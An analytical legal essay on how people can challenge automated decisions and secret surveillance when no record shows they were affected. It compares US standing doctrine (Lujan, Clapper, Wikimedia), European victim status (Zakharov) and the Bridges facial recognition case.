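# Contesting AI decisions when the affected person cannot show they were affected

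## Standing, proof and the missing record

People disadvantaged by an automated decision can often challenge it in court or before a regulator. They normally start from a record of the decision, such as a refusal letter, an entry in a file, or a notice that names them and the outcome. Some automated systems leave no such record. They may compare a face with a watchlist and then erase the facial data, choose which users will see an advertisement, or rank job applications before any human opens them. People affected by these systems may have a good legal complaint but no way to show that they were affected.

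A woman who walks past a police facial recognition camera may be unable to show that it scanned her. The software computes a biometric template from each face (a string of numbers that it can compare with others) and deletes the template at once if it finds no match on the police list. She may have noticed a sign, but she does not know whether the camera captured her face. The police know roughly how many faces the system scanned, but they cannot tell whether hers was one of them. A court would want evidence that she was there and that the software processed her face.

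A fifty-four-year-old woman looks for a flat online. A landlord has told the platform to show an advertisement only to people under fifty. She sees other advertisements and has no reason to suspect that one is missing. The platform has a record of the landlord's settings and probably of who saw the advertisement, but it has no entry for her. A court would want her to show that she would have seen the advertisement without the age limit, and that she lost something by not seeing it.

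In the evening she receives an email rejecting her job application. This time she knows the outcome, but only the employer and the vendor know whether a person read the application or the vendor's software scored it. If she alleges discrimination, a court would expect her to name the practice that excluded her and show that it disadvantages people like her. The three episodes resemble real lawsuits over police cameras in Wales (*Bridges*), housing advertisements (*Opiotennione*) and hiring software (*Mobley*).

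The affected person's difficulties fall under three legal headings. Standing is the link to a dispute that a person must show before a court will hear their claim. The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the court of a fact, and to lose if it stays unproved. Rules of evidence govern what she can make the other side hand over and what she can use. Iwan-Sojka (2025), in *Legal Standing in Algorithmic Harm Cases*, drew much the same division from Dutch and Australian litigation over welfare software. Iwan-Sojka regards proof and access to information as the main obstacles, but a court decides standing first and, if it refuses standing, never reaches the other two.

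The burden of proof matters so much here because a court cannot leave the question open. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that an auditor who checks a claim such as "a person approves every external email" should return one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A claim is undecidable if, for instance, the log that would settle it was lost in a storage migration. If nobody can establish whether the camera scanned the woman's face, a judge must still rule against one side, ordinarily hers.

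### Standing in the US federal courts

The modern American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show:

- injury in fact, meaning harm to a legally protected interest that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent rather than conjectural;
- traceability, meaning that the injury comes from the defendant's conduct and not from the independent act of someone outside the case;
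- redressability, meaning that a favourable ruling would be likely, and not just conceivably able, to repair the injury.

The plaintiff must establish each element, with stronger support as the case goes on. In the complaint, general allegations may be enough, because the court presumes that specific facts support them. At summary judgment, when the court decides whether the case needs a trial, the plaintiff must set out those facts in sworn statements or other evidence. At trial, the plaintiff must prove any of those facts that the defendant disputes. With only a plausible story, the woman might therefore get through the first stage but fail at the second, unless court-ordered disclosure has turned up something about her in the meantime, which it will not do if the police erased the scan.

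*Lujan* shows how strict this is. Conservationists sued because US agencies could help fund projects abroad without consulting on endangered species. One of them had visited Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards, but had no current plans to go. The Court was willing to assume that the projects threatened the animals, but the suit still failed because a plaintiff must be "among the injured". By the same logic, proof that an AI system harms people does not give standing to someone who cannot show that she is one of them.

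Under another passage in *Lujan*, there is ordinarily little question that government action injured a plaintiff who was its direct object. This should help her, since a person whom the police scan is clearly a direct object of their action, but she must first show that the scan took place.

Later rulings made standing harder to establish. EPIC's *Article III Standing*, an overview by a US privacy group that has opposed this trend in court, traces it through *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged thousands of credit files as belonging to people on a government list that includes alleged terrorists and drug traffickers. By five votes to four, the justices held that only people who could prove the bureau had passed the false report to a third party had standing. The others had the same false flag in their files, but a breach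 of the statute was not enough on its own to give them standing.

The Court restated the test in August 2026 in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation*. A five-justice majority thought a preservation group probably lacked standing to stop the new White House ballroom because its member's only injury was distaste for the design. On that reasoning, an objection to police cameras looks weak if the person objecting cannot show that a camera scanned her.

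She might argue that the refusal to tell her anything is itself an injury, but the law on this is unsettled. Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) described courts as still struggling, nearly five years on, to apply *TransUnion* to suits under public disclosure laws. In any case, those laws bind government bodies, so they would not apply to the landlord or the employer.

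### Why the record is missing

What a claimant can do about missing proof depends on why it is missing. There are five common reasons.

1. Never created. The system acts without writing anything down about the person. A platform may log everyone who saw an advertisement and have no entry for those who did not. No court order can recover such a record, although the advertiser's settings may survive.
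2. Deleted by design. The operator held the data briefly and then erased it, as with no-match deletion, the immediate erasure of a scan that matches nobody on the list. Proof has to come from elsewhere, such as the time and place of the deployment.
3. Held but secret. A complete record exists, and the operator will neither show it nor, sometimes, confirm that it exists.
4. Held but not linkable to a person. The operator has the data but no name or other detail that would connect it to the claimant. Disclosure produces a file that nobody can match to her.
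5. The person never learned there was a decision. The record may be full and easy to find, but she has no reason to ask for it.

More than one reason can apply to the same case. With the missing housing advertisement, nobody created a record and the person never knew the advertisement was missing. Secret interception by intelligence agencies falls mainly under the third reason, and the police cameras mainly under the second. Hiring software and credit checks often involve the fifth.

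Iwan-Sojka describes SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud that linked government data, mostly about poorer districts, and generated risk reports on individuals. The state kept the reports for two years without telling the people concerned. Dutch law requires a "sufficient interest" from anyone who sues, and an individual complaining about data processing must make a plausible case that the processing affected their own private life. But the law also allows associations and foundations to sue in defence of other people's similar interests, and the court in The Hague admitted civil society groups on that basis, without anyone having to obtain a risk report first. The drawback, in Iwan-Sojka's view, is that such a suit is meant to take the risk model out of use and does not address the harm to any one person.

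Even a surviving log may not prove much. Zhao distinguishes the integrity of a log from its completeness, since signatures can show that nobody altered the entries but not that every event was recorded. This is a problem for anyone claiming that something did not happen. To prove from a log that an advertisement never reached her, a person needs a log that is complete for the whole period, and ideally a second one that the operator did not write. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a related point about the EU's AI Act, that an operator can meet the letter of a logging duty with records that still fail to support the finding somebody needs.

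### Data minimisation

The obvious remedy is to keep more records, but European privacy law restricts this. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what the purpose needs, a rule called data minimisation, and Article 5(1)(e) limits how long an organisation may store the data. Article 5(2) requires the organisation to demonstrate that it complies. *SoK* (2025), a survey of minimisation techniques in machine learning, treats that duty as part of minimisation, so a developer should be able to justify each choice about what to collect. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep records of their processing for regulators, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) notes, but those records describe categories of people and data and would not mention the woman.

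Many organisations have stored every log they can, to be safe. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) warns against this because logging personal data is itself processing. In 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about people's erasure requests in its logs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to checking compliance, recommends keeping "only necessary records". This is sound advice, but it leaves open whose needs make a record necessary. For example, a passer-by who wants to sue might need a list of passers-by that is of no use for finding a wanted man.

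The police would need a searchable log of every face, with the time and place of each scan, to confirm later that a camera had scanned a particular person. For most people in it, that log would be a worse intrusion than the scan. Deleting the scans protects people from tracking but also removes the evidence they would need to sue the police. Privacy and the ability to sue conflict as long as the only available proof is a file on each individual.

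### Research that starts from a known decision

Nearly all the work by philosophers and computer scientists on contesting automated decisions is about people who already know that a decision exists. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that gives a person a sufficient basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They study counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income", and find them poor at exposing errors in the data or the computation. They suggest letting people run a limited number of test cases through the model themselves. They also observe that the developer has to show that the model is reliable overall, while the person has to detect the error. Someone who doesn't know about the decision can't start looking for errors in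 it.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) begins its definition with the word "Assume" and takes for granted a decision about an individual. Let p(x) be the probability that a person with features x has some property, such as being someone who will repay a loan, and let τ be the lender's approval threshold. The correct decision on those features is to approve when p(x) > τ. The lender actually uses an estimated model p̂ and recorded features x̃, either of which may be wrong, and approves when p̂(x̃) > τ. If the two decisions differ, the person can contest the result on epistemic grounds. If the lender refuses someone who would in fact have repaid, she can contest it on stronger, normative grounds.

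They also argue that standard explanations show only that the model errs somewhere near the person's case. Three other kinds of evidence can overturn the decision itself: equally good models that disagree about her, mistakes in x̃, and relevant facts that the model never considered. They think the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three. In the police camera case, though, x̃ is the template that the software has just erased, and the outcome, no match, may be correct. The woman objects to having been scanned at all, and neither ground covers that.

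*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) provides some evidence of how much access to information matters. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Claimants with at least partial evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases. Those without it succeeded in 1 of 11, and public outcry and pressure from legislators decided that one. The difference probably overstates the effect of access. Stewart coded the cases alone and accepts that selection effects are substantial. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could state specific, testable claims, so the measure of access is partly a measure of success.

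The condition for entering the sample matters more here. Every case involved an adverse decision and somebody who tried to contest it. Stewart notes that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and that people without evidence may not realise they have a claim. The earliest of Stewart's five failures of contestation is a rejection without reasons, but the woman who never saw the housing advertisement did not receive a rejection at all.

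In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) defines a sufficient record as one that is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, including who decided, on what material, under which rule, and where a challenge can go. Brandes then tested the EU's public database of online platforms' reasons for restricting content and found that its format fully answers four of the ten. None of 25 real statements named a route for a challenge, though the law requires that information in the notice to the affected user. Brandes also built a false record that passed every automated check, so its truth had to be tested against something outside the record.

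According to Brandes, an outcome that follows mechanically from an agreed rule needs only an ordinary event log, not a decision record. A no-match result at a fixed threshold seems to be that kind of outcome, so even under this demanding standard the police camera would need only an event log.

### Disparate impact and the lack of information

In discrimination law, a plaintiff can prove disparate impact (called indirect discrimination in Europe) without insight into anyone's reasoning. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Under Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, the plaintiff must first make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer. This requires identifying a particular practice and showing that it causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with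 business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that algorithms make such claims easier, though many scholars believe the opposite. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a huge class action failed because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion, and the plaintiffs could not point to a common practice. Screening software is a common practice almost by definition. An expert can run it on a set of applications, compare the results by race or sex, remove a feature and run it again. The expert does not need to know how the software works, because the prima facie case concerns only its inputs and outputs. An employer who cannot explain the model will, if anything, find it harder to prove business necessity.

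Successful suits have been rare, and Kim and Eisler argue that the reason is "not legal but informational". Applicants often do not know that an algorithm handled their application, or which algorithm in a chain of several harmed them. Those who do know see only their own result, not the figures for each group. Kim and Eisler treat standing, trade secrets and doubts about vendors' liability as secondary.

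They are persuasive about the doctrine and less so about standing. In a federal court the two problems are hard to separate, because under *Lujan* a plaintiff who lacks information also lacks standing once specific facts are required. Re-running the software also requires that someone kept the version in use at the time. Stewart would oblige organisations to test that same version, and compares its loss to situations in which courts draw an adverse inference that evidence a party failed to keep would have hurt that party.

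Kim and Eisler want three reforms: standing for testers who submit invented applications, compulsory reporting of outcomes by protected group, and a right for regulators to audit aggregate results. Testers have a precedent in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which let a tester sue over false information about available housing even if she did not intend to rent. But she was a real person who had been lied to, and a court could well ask who is injured when the applicant is fictitious. Reporting and audits avoid this problem because they expose a disparity without any victim having to notice it.

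They do need an authority willing to act on the figures. In a June 2026 memo, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel indicated that the administration would no longer pursue disparate impact claims. The statute still allows private suits, and a later administration can reverse that position. Until one does, much of the enforcement at the federal level depends on individual plaintiffs, who must show that the software judged them.

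## Secret interception: suing without proof of having been watched

An intelligence agency that taps phone and internet traffic usually knows what it has collected but keeps its records secret. Courts have dealt with this problem for almost fifty years, and the two best-known lines of cases reach nearly opposite results. US federal courts expect a plaintiff to show that the agency has intercepted her communications or is about to. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes accepts a complaint from anyone the surveillance law could apply to.

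### *Clapper* and its five contingencies

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). It concerned section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 to let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without naming each target to a judge. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approves only the general procedures. The government may not target Americans under section 702, but it can collect their side of a conversation with a foreigner it targets.

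American lawyers, journalists, human rights researchers and organisations such as Amnesty sued on the day the provision became law. They regularly phoned and emailed people likely to interest US intelligence, including former detainees and relatives of men held at Guantánamo Bay. They argued that there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept some of these conversations, and an appeals court agreed.

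By five votes to four, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Before the plaintiffs suffered one, five things would have to happen:

1. the government decides to target their foreign contacts;
2. it uses section 702 and not some other surveillance power;
3. the special court approves its procedures;
4. it succeeds in intercepting the contacts' communications;
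5. the plaintiffs are parties to the particular communications it intercepts.

The plaintiffs did not know whom the government targeted, so the majority regarded the whole chain as speculation. The second link raised a separate problem because the government had other surveillance powers that nobody was challenging. Even a plaintiff who proved an interception would have to show that it was made under section 702, and an outsider would find it hard to know both that the agency had listened and which legal authority it had relied on.

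The plaintiffs also pointed to costs they had already incurred, such as travelling to meet contacts in person. The majority replied that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money out of fear of a harm that is not certainly impending, because anyone could then lower the standard simply by spending money. In a footnote, the majority conceded that some earlier cases had required only a "substantial risk" of harm, but thought the plaintiffs had not shown that either.

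Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, treated the question as one of probability, because nobody disputed that an interception would be a concrete injury (unlike the undisclosed false flags in *TransUnion*). He thought interception very likely, for four reasons. The plaintiffs' conversations were of the kind that section 702 covers. The government had a strong motive to listen to them. It had done so before, intercepting some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client under the older law. And it had the capacity, since the special court had approved 1,674 of the 1,676 applications it received in 2011, and the government had withdrawn the other two. Breyer asked whether a court would turn away homeowners threatened by an unlawful dam because the risk of flooding was only 60 per cent and not 90.

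Suppose, to illustrate the disagreement, that each call a lawyer makes has a one per cent chance of interception, independently of the others. After 300 calls, the chance that the agency has intercepted at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, which supports Breyer's claim that the government would intercept "at least some" of the conversations. But the calls are not independent, because if the government never targets the client, it misses all 300. So the outcome depended mostly on the first two links. Breyer was willing to infer those from motive and past conduct, while the majority wanted specific facts that only the government had.

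### The promise of notice to defendants

The plaintiffs objected that if they could not sue, nobody could. The majority answered that this was false, and that it would not be a reason to find standing even if it were true. The special court reviews the government's procedures, and a phone or internet company can challenge an order to assist. Above all, if the government plans to use section 702 material against someone in court, it must tell that person in advance, and they can contest the surveillance. If prosecutors charged one of the plaintiffs' foreign clients, the plaintiff representing that client would also have better evidence for a suit.

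Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, arguing for the government, had given the justices the same assurance about notice. It proved wrong within months, because Justice Department prosecutors had not been telling defendants when the evidence against them derived from section 702 surveillance. After an internal dispute, the department changed its practice. In October 2013 it gave the first such notice to Jamshid Muhtorov, whom it was prosecuting in Colorado on terrorism charges. The majority's one example of a defendant who had received notice came from 2005, before section 702 existed. So when the Court relied on this route in February 2013, the route had not yet worked for anyone watched under section 702.

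Notice now works to some extent. Muhtorov obtained a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful, although the appeals court decided in 2021 that it was. But the government notifies only the people it uses the material against. If an agency watches someone for years and they are never charged, they hear nothing, and that is probably the position of most Americans whose conversations the government collects under section 702.

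### *Wikimedia*: enough evidence, and still no trial

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found a way around the chain of contingencies. In 2015 it sued over Upstream, a programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) collects messages from the cables that carry internet traffic between networks. Its argument for standing had three steps:

- Wikimedia's communications cross every cable that carries internet traffic into or out of the United States.
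- The NSA monitors at least one of those cables.
- On a cable that it monitors, the NSA copies everything before searching for its targets.

If all three are true, the NSA has copied some of Wikimedia's communications, whoever it was looking for. Eight other organisations sued alongside Wikimedia, but they could not claim that their communications travelled on every cable. They argued instead that, to meet its goals, the NSA must be copying nearly all international traffic. The appeals court dismissed their claims in 2017 because this argument had too little support.

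*Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (2021), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, sets out the evidence on each step. The government did not contest the first. On the second, Wikimedia relied on a declassified 2011 opinion of the surveillance court, which recorded a government concession that the NSA "will acquire" certain communications if they travel over an international internet link that it is monitoring. An NSA witness confirmed that the sentence was accurate but said that the meaning of "international Internet link" was classified. The judges accepted that the phrase could conceivably be code for something else, but found it reasonable to give it its ordinary meaning.

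Two experts disagreed about the third step. Henning Schulzrinne, for the government, said that the NSA could in theory program a router to filter traffic by internet address before copying it, and so exclude Wikimedia's. Scott Bradner, for Wikimedia, agreed that this was possible but thought it improbable, because the NSA would have to put its own device in the core of a provider's network or reveal its filters to the provider's staff. He thought the NSA was more likely to use an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a cable, duplicating everything. The trial judge had excluded Bradner's opinion as speculation about the NSA's priorities. The appeals court did not need that opinion, because it read "will acquire" to mean any such communication on a monitored link, which implies that the NSA copies them all.

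Two of the three judges therefore held that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go to trial. Its evidence also included a government report of more than 120,000 section 702 targets in 2017, which makes the first link of the chain in *Clapper* look much less speculative.

Wikimedia lost anyway because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash could not obtain documents about the crash. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. In Wikimedia's case, the Director of National Intelligence claimed it over seven categories of information, including who is subject to Upstream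 surveillance, where the NSA conducts it and how it works.

The state secrets privilege ended the whole case in *Wikimedia*, whereas in *Reynolds* it only kept out some documents. The trial judge had reasoned that the government could not defend itself without showing how Upstream operates, so going any further would put secrets at risk. A majority of the appeals court agreed. Judge Diaz was in the majority on both standing and the privilege, joined by Judge Motz on standing and Judge Rushing on the privilege. According to the Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. court upholds dismissal of lawsuit against NSA on 'state secrets' grounds*, Motz warned that the ruling stood for "a sweeping proposition" about when a court may dismiss a suit.

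Wikimedia had asked the court to use a procedure in the surveillance statute that lets a judge examine secret material, without showing it to the other side, to decide whether the surveillance of an "aggrieved person" was lawful. The trial judge refused because Wikimedia had not yet proved that it was such a person, although the proof it lacked was in the secret material. The appeals court held that the procedure applies only when the government itself wants to use surveillance evidence. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the procedure does not displace the state secrets privilege, and in 2023 it declined to hear Wikimedia's appeal. A plaintiff can therefore meet the requirement in *Clapper* and still lose because the government says that its defence is secret.

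### The Strasbourg approach

Standing under the European Convention on Human Rights is called victim status, and it normally requires that the violation affected the applicant personally. As in the United States, people cannot ordinarily challenge a law in the abstract. The Strasbourg court made an exception for secret surveillance in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), a complaint by five German jurists who could not say that anyone had intercepted their mail or calls.

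The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) quotes the reasoning at length. If people can complain only when they know the state is watching them, secret surveillance could leave Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life and correspondence, largely "reduced to a nullity". The Court found it unacceptable that a person could lose a right simply because the state kept them unaware of its violation. It added that the threat of surveillance can itself restrict free communication, and so interferes with the rights of every user of the post or telephone. The majority in *Clapper* rejected both arguments. It gave no weight to the prospect that nobody could sue, and held that a chilling effect arising from fear of surveillance is not an injury.

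After *Klass*, the case law split. People who alleged that an agency had actually collected information about them had to show a "reasonable likelihood" that it had, while people who challenged the legislation in general could rely on its mere existence. *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010) began to reconcile the two approaches. After his controversial criminal conviction, Malcolm Kennedy suspected that the authorities were intercepting his small business's calls. The Court said it must consider both the remedies available in the applicant's own country and the risk to the applicant. Where people cannot challenge suspected surveillance at home, public suspicion of abuse is not unjustified, and the Court should examine the case more closely even if the actual risk is low.

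In *Zakharov* the Court turned this into a test with two parts:

1. **Scope of the law.** Could the legislation possibly affect the applicant? It could if it targets a group to which they belong, or if it covers all users of a communication service.
2. **Remedies at home.** Does the country offer an effective remedy to someone who suspects surveillance? If it does not, the applicant need not show any risk that the authorities watched them. If it does, the applicant must show that their personal situation puts them potentially at risk.

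Roman Zakharov, a Russian magazine editor, complained that the law let the security services intercept any mobile phone call. He did not claim that they had intercepted his. The law covered all users of Russian mobile networks, which satisfied the first part of the Court's test. On the second, Russia never told people about interceptions, and its remedies helped only people who already had information about one. He therefore did not have to show any personal risk. The Court then examined the law itself and found that it violated Article 8.

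Applicants have to show less when domestic remedies are weaker, so a state that closes its own courts to complaints becomes easier to sue in Strasbourg. I think this is the most useful feature of the test, because under the American rule a government becomes harder to sue when it reveals less about its surveillance.

Later cases follow this scheme. *Surveillance measures* (2025), a summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, lists rulings that applied the same test to Bulgaria in 2022 and Poland in 2024. It also covers bulk interception, in which an agency collects traffic wholesale and searches it afterwards. If domestic remedies are limited, the mere possibility of such interception can be enough to sue. In a 2024 case against France, applicants whom police had arrested on the basis of data from a closed messaging network did not have to show that they had used it, because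 that would have meant incriminating themselves. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Court was similarly flexible about proof that police had used facial recognition.

However, victim status only allows the Court to hear the complaint. The applicants in *Klass* and *Kennedy* had that status and still lost, because the Court found that German and British law contained adequate safeguards. Zakharov won a ruling on Russian legislation but never learned whether anyone had listened to his calls.

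### One claimant under both tests

A hypothetical claimant is an interpreter who phones witnesses in Syria for a firm of asylum lawyers. She suspects that an intelligence agency listens to the calls but has no evidence.

If she is an American suing over section 702, she fails at the first step in *Clapper*, because she cannot show that the government has targeted any of her witnesses. A leaked document naming one of them would help, but she would still have to show that the agency was using section 702. She cannot use Wikimedia's argument either, because a few hundred calls do not cross every cable. Even if she gathered enough evidence for a trial, the government could claim the state secrets privilege.

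Suppose she lives in a Convention country whose law allows any call to be intercepted, with no notice and no effective remedy. After trying any remedies that exist, she can apply to the European Court of Human Rights without mentioning her calls to Syria. If her country does offer an effective remedy, she must show that her situation puts her potentially at risk of interception, and her regular calls to a conflict zone would probably be enough. A baker who phones only a sister in the next town could bring a case in the first country but probably not in the second.

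### Tribunals that investigate without proof

Some countries let a person who suspects surveillance ask an independent body to look at the files. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal has filled this role since 2000. A complainant needs no proof of interception. The tribunal can require the agencies to produce their records, and it examines secret evidence in closed session. It can also hold public hearings on assumed facts, deciding whether interception would have been lawful if it had taken place.

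A complainant who loses, as Kennedy did, learns only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour. That may mean that nobody watched them, or that somebody did so lawfully. A complainant who wins learns more. In 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had kept Amnesty International's intercepted emails for longer than its internal rules allowed. Amnesty's American branch had lost in *Clapper* two years earlier for lack of evidence. Complainants before the tribunal must still meet a low threshold. When several hundred people filed near-identical complaints after a campaign, the tribunal adopted the "potentially at risk" standard from *Zakharov*.

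The US Data Protection Review Court does not tell complainants whether they were watched. The United States created it for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the 2023 arrangement under which companies can transfer personal data from Europe to America. A European complains to their national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to a civil liberties officer in the US intelligence community. The complainant does not have to show that US intelligence collected their data. If they are dissatisfied with the officer's review, three of the court's judges review the case again, assisted by a special advocate who argues for the complainant's interests. Whatever the judges decide, the complainant receives the same reply, which neither confirms nor denies surveillance and states only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

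Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of the French data protection authority, has challenged this arrangement in the EU courts in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the review court is not independent and that US agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. *Transatlantic data transfers*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, observes that the judges ruled on the merits without deciding whether he had standing, so they did not settle whether a private individual can bring such a case.

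Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to annul the decision behind the framework (*Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, EUR-Lex, 2025). He was still waiting for a ruling in mid-November 2026, when *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that Max Schrems, the campaigner whose cases brought down two earlier frameworks, was drafting his own challenge. Schrems relies on *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a trade commissioner without cause. At the conference Duball covered, a European Commission official said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The official has a point, but the review court's independence rests on an executive order and a regulation, which a later administration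 could rewrite.

A regulator cannot always sue in the individual's place. In 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol, the EU police agency, to sort or delete large amounts of personal data. EU legislators then changed the law to let Europol keep processing some of that data, and the supervisor sued. In November 2026 the Court of Justice refused to hear the case because the change did not directly affect the supervisor's own legal position. Somebody else will therefore have to challenge the law. Alexandersson (2026) argues in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the ruling makes the supervisor pointless, but that seems too strong, since the supervisor keeps its powers over Europol.

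### Would easier standing tip off the targets?

The main defence of the American rule is that, without it, a terrorist could find out about surveillance by filing a lawsuit. At the hearing in *Clapper*, someone suggested that the government could tell the judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. The majority replied that the judge's next step would reveal the answer, because if the case went ahead, the plaintiff would know that the government was listening.

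A court's response tips off a target only if it would have been different for someone the agency was not watching. Under *Zakharov*, victim status depends on the published law, the available remedies and what applicants can say about their own lives, so the response is the same whether or not the agency was watching the applicant. The Data Protection Review Court's standard letter is also the same in either case. The British tribunal does reveal something when it finds for a complainant, but only where the agency has broken the rules.

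The objection has more force against a suit like Wikimedia's. A trial there could have exposed which cables the NSA taps and how it filters them, which would be useful to people outside the case. Strasbourg mostly avoids this problem by judging the legislation, which is public. A court that wants to know what an agency actually did has to look at secret evidence, and realistically either a judge or tribunal sees it in private or nobody does. Britain's experience suggests that private inspection is workable, at least while the agency still has its files. It would be much less useful against an operator that erases its data within seconds.

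## Police cameras that keep no record of the people they scan

London's Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition since 2016, and South Wales Police began trials at large public events in 2017. Both forces erase nearly everyone's facial data within moments of the scan.

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty. The judges described the technology in six stages:

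1. Compiling a watchlist. The police choose photographs of people they want to find, mostly from custody records, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers.
2. Capturing images. A camera films people as they walk into view.
3. Detecting faces. The software finds the faces in the footage and isolates each one.
4. Extracting features. It computes a biometric template from each face.
5. Comparing. It compares that template with the ones on the watchlist.
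6. Matching. It gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold, which the police can usually adjust.

After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and takes no further action if they seem to show different people. The system raises many false alarms if the threshold is too low and misses people on the list if it is too high.

South Wales Police used the system on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, generally with 400 to 800 people on the watchlists. It could scan 50 faces a second, and the force meant to process as many people as possible. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in all, although some people probably passed the cameras more than once. The force had no interest in the overwhelming majority of them. It kept the resulting data for these periods:

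| Data | How long the force kept it |
|---|---|
| Video from the cameras | 31 days |
| Face images with no match | Immediate deletion |
| Biometric templates of passers-by, matched or not | Immediate deletion |
| Face images that raised an alert | Up to 24 hours after the deployment |
| Match report, including the person's name | 31 days |
| Watchlist images and their templates | Up to 24 hours after the deployment |

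For up to a day, an expert with the video, the software and the watchlist could in principle repeat the whole comparison. For the rest of the month, the video might still show that somebody walked past. After that, the force's remaining paperwork describes the deployment, not the people in front of the cameras.

### A claim filed after the footage had gone

Bridges complained about two deployments. On 21 December 2017, a police van with cameras stood in Queen Street, a busy shopping area in Cardiff, from 8 am to 4 pm. Bridges said he had been six to ten feet from the van and had not seen any signs beforehand. On 27 March 2018, the force used the cameras at an arena hosting a defence exhibition, and Bridges was among the protesters outside. He said he was 25 to 30 metres from the van, and closer at one point.

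He filed his claim on 3 October 2018. If the force kept to its retention periods, it would have deleted the Queen Street video more than eight months earlier and the arena video more than five months earlier.

Filing sooner might not have saved the footage. Claimants in England and Wales normally have up to three months to seek judicial review, the procedure for challenging the lawfulness of a public body's actions. Someone who used all of that time would be two months too late for the footage. To preserve it, they would have to suspect that the police had scanned them and ask the force within 31 days to keep it.

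South Wales Police could not check whether its cameras had recorded Bridges on either day, or whether the software had processed his face. The force accepted, for what the Court of Appeal called "pragmatic reasons", his evidence that he was there both times and that the cameras had recorded him. It did not dispute his standing or his victim status, so the courts could consider directly whether the scanning was lawful.

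The concession probably suited both sides, who were treating the case as a test to get early guidance from the courts before other forces adopted the technology. If the force had contested the point, it would also have had to tell the judges that it did not know whom it had scanned.

If the force had refused, Bridges would have had to show that the software had more likely than not processed his face. His own statement was evidence, and the force had nothing to contradict it. That would probably have been enough for Queen Street, because he was a few feet from the van and the force had set up its cameras to capture anyone who came within range. The arena is more doubtful because the cameras there pointed at the entrance, and a judge could have believed everything Bridges said and still not been satisfied that he came close enough.

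If Bridges had failed to prove that the cameras scanned him on either date, that would not necessarily have ended his case. He also challenged the force's continuing use of the cameras, because he lived in the area and they might well scan him again. That part of his claim resembles complaints the Strasbourg court accepts under *Zakharov*, which come from people whom surveillance might affect. But he had also asked for damages, and a court could hardly have awarded those for a scan he couldn't prove.

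Because the force conceded the point, the judges did not have to decide how much proof such a claimant needs. Another force could dispute it, especially if the claimant wanted compensation and the force did not need a test case.

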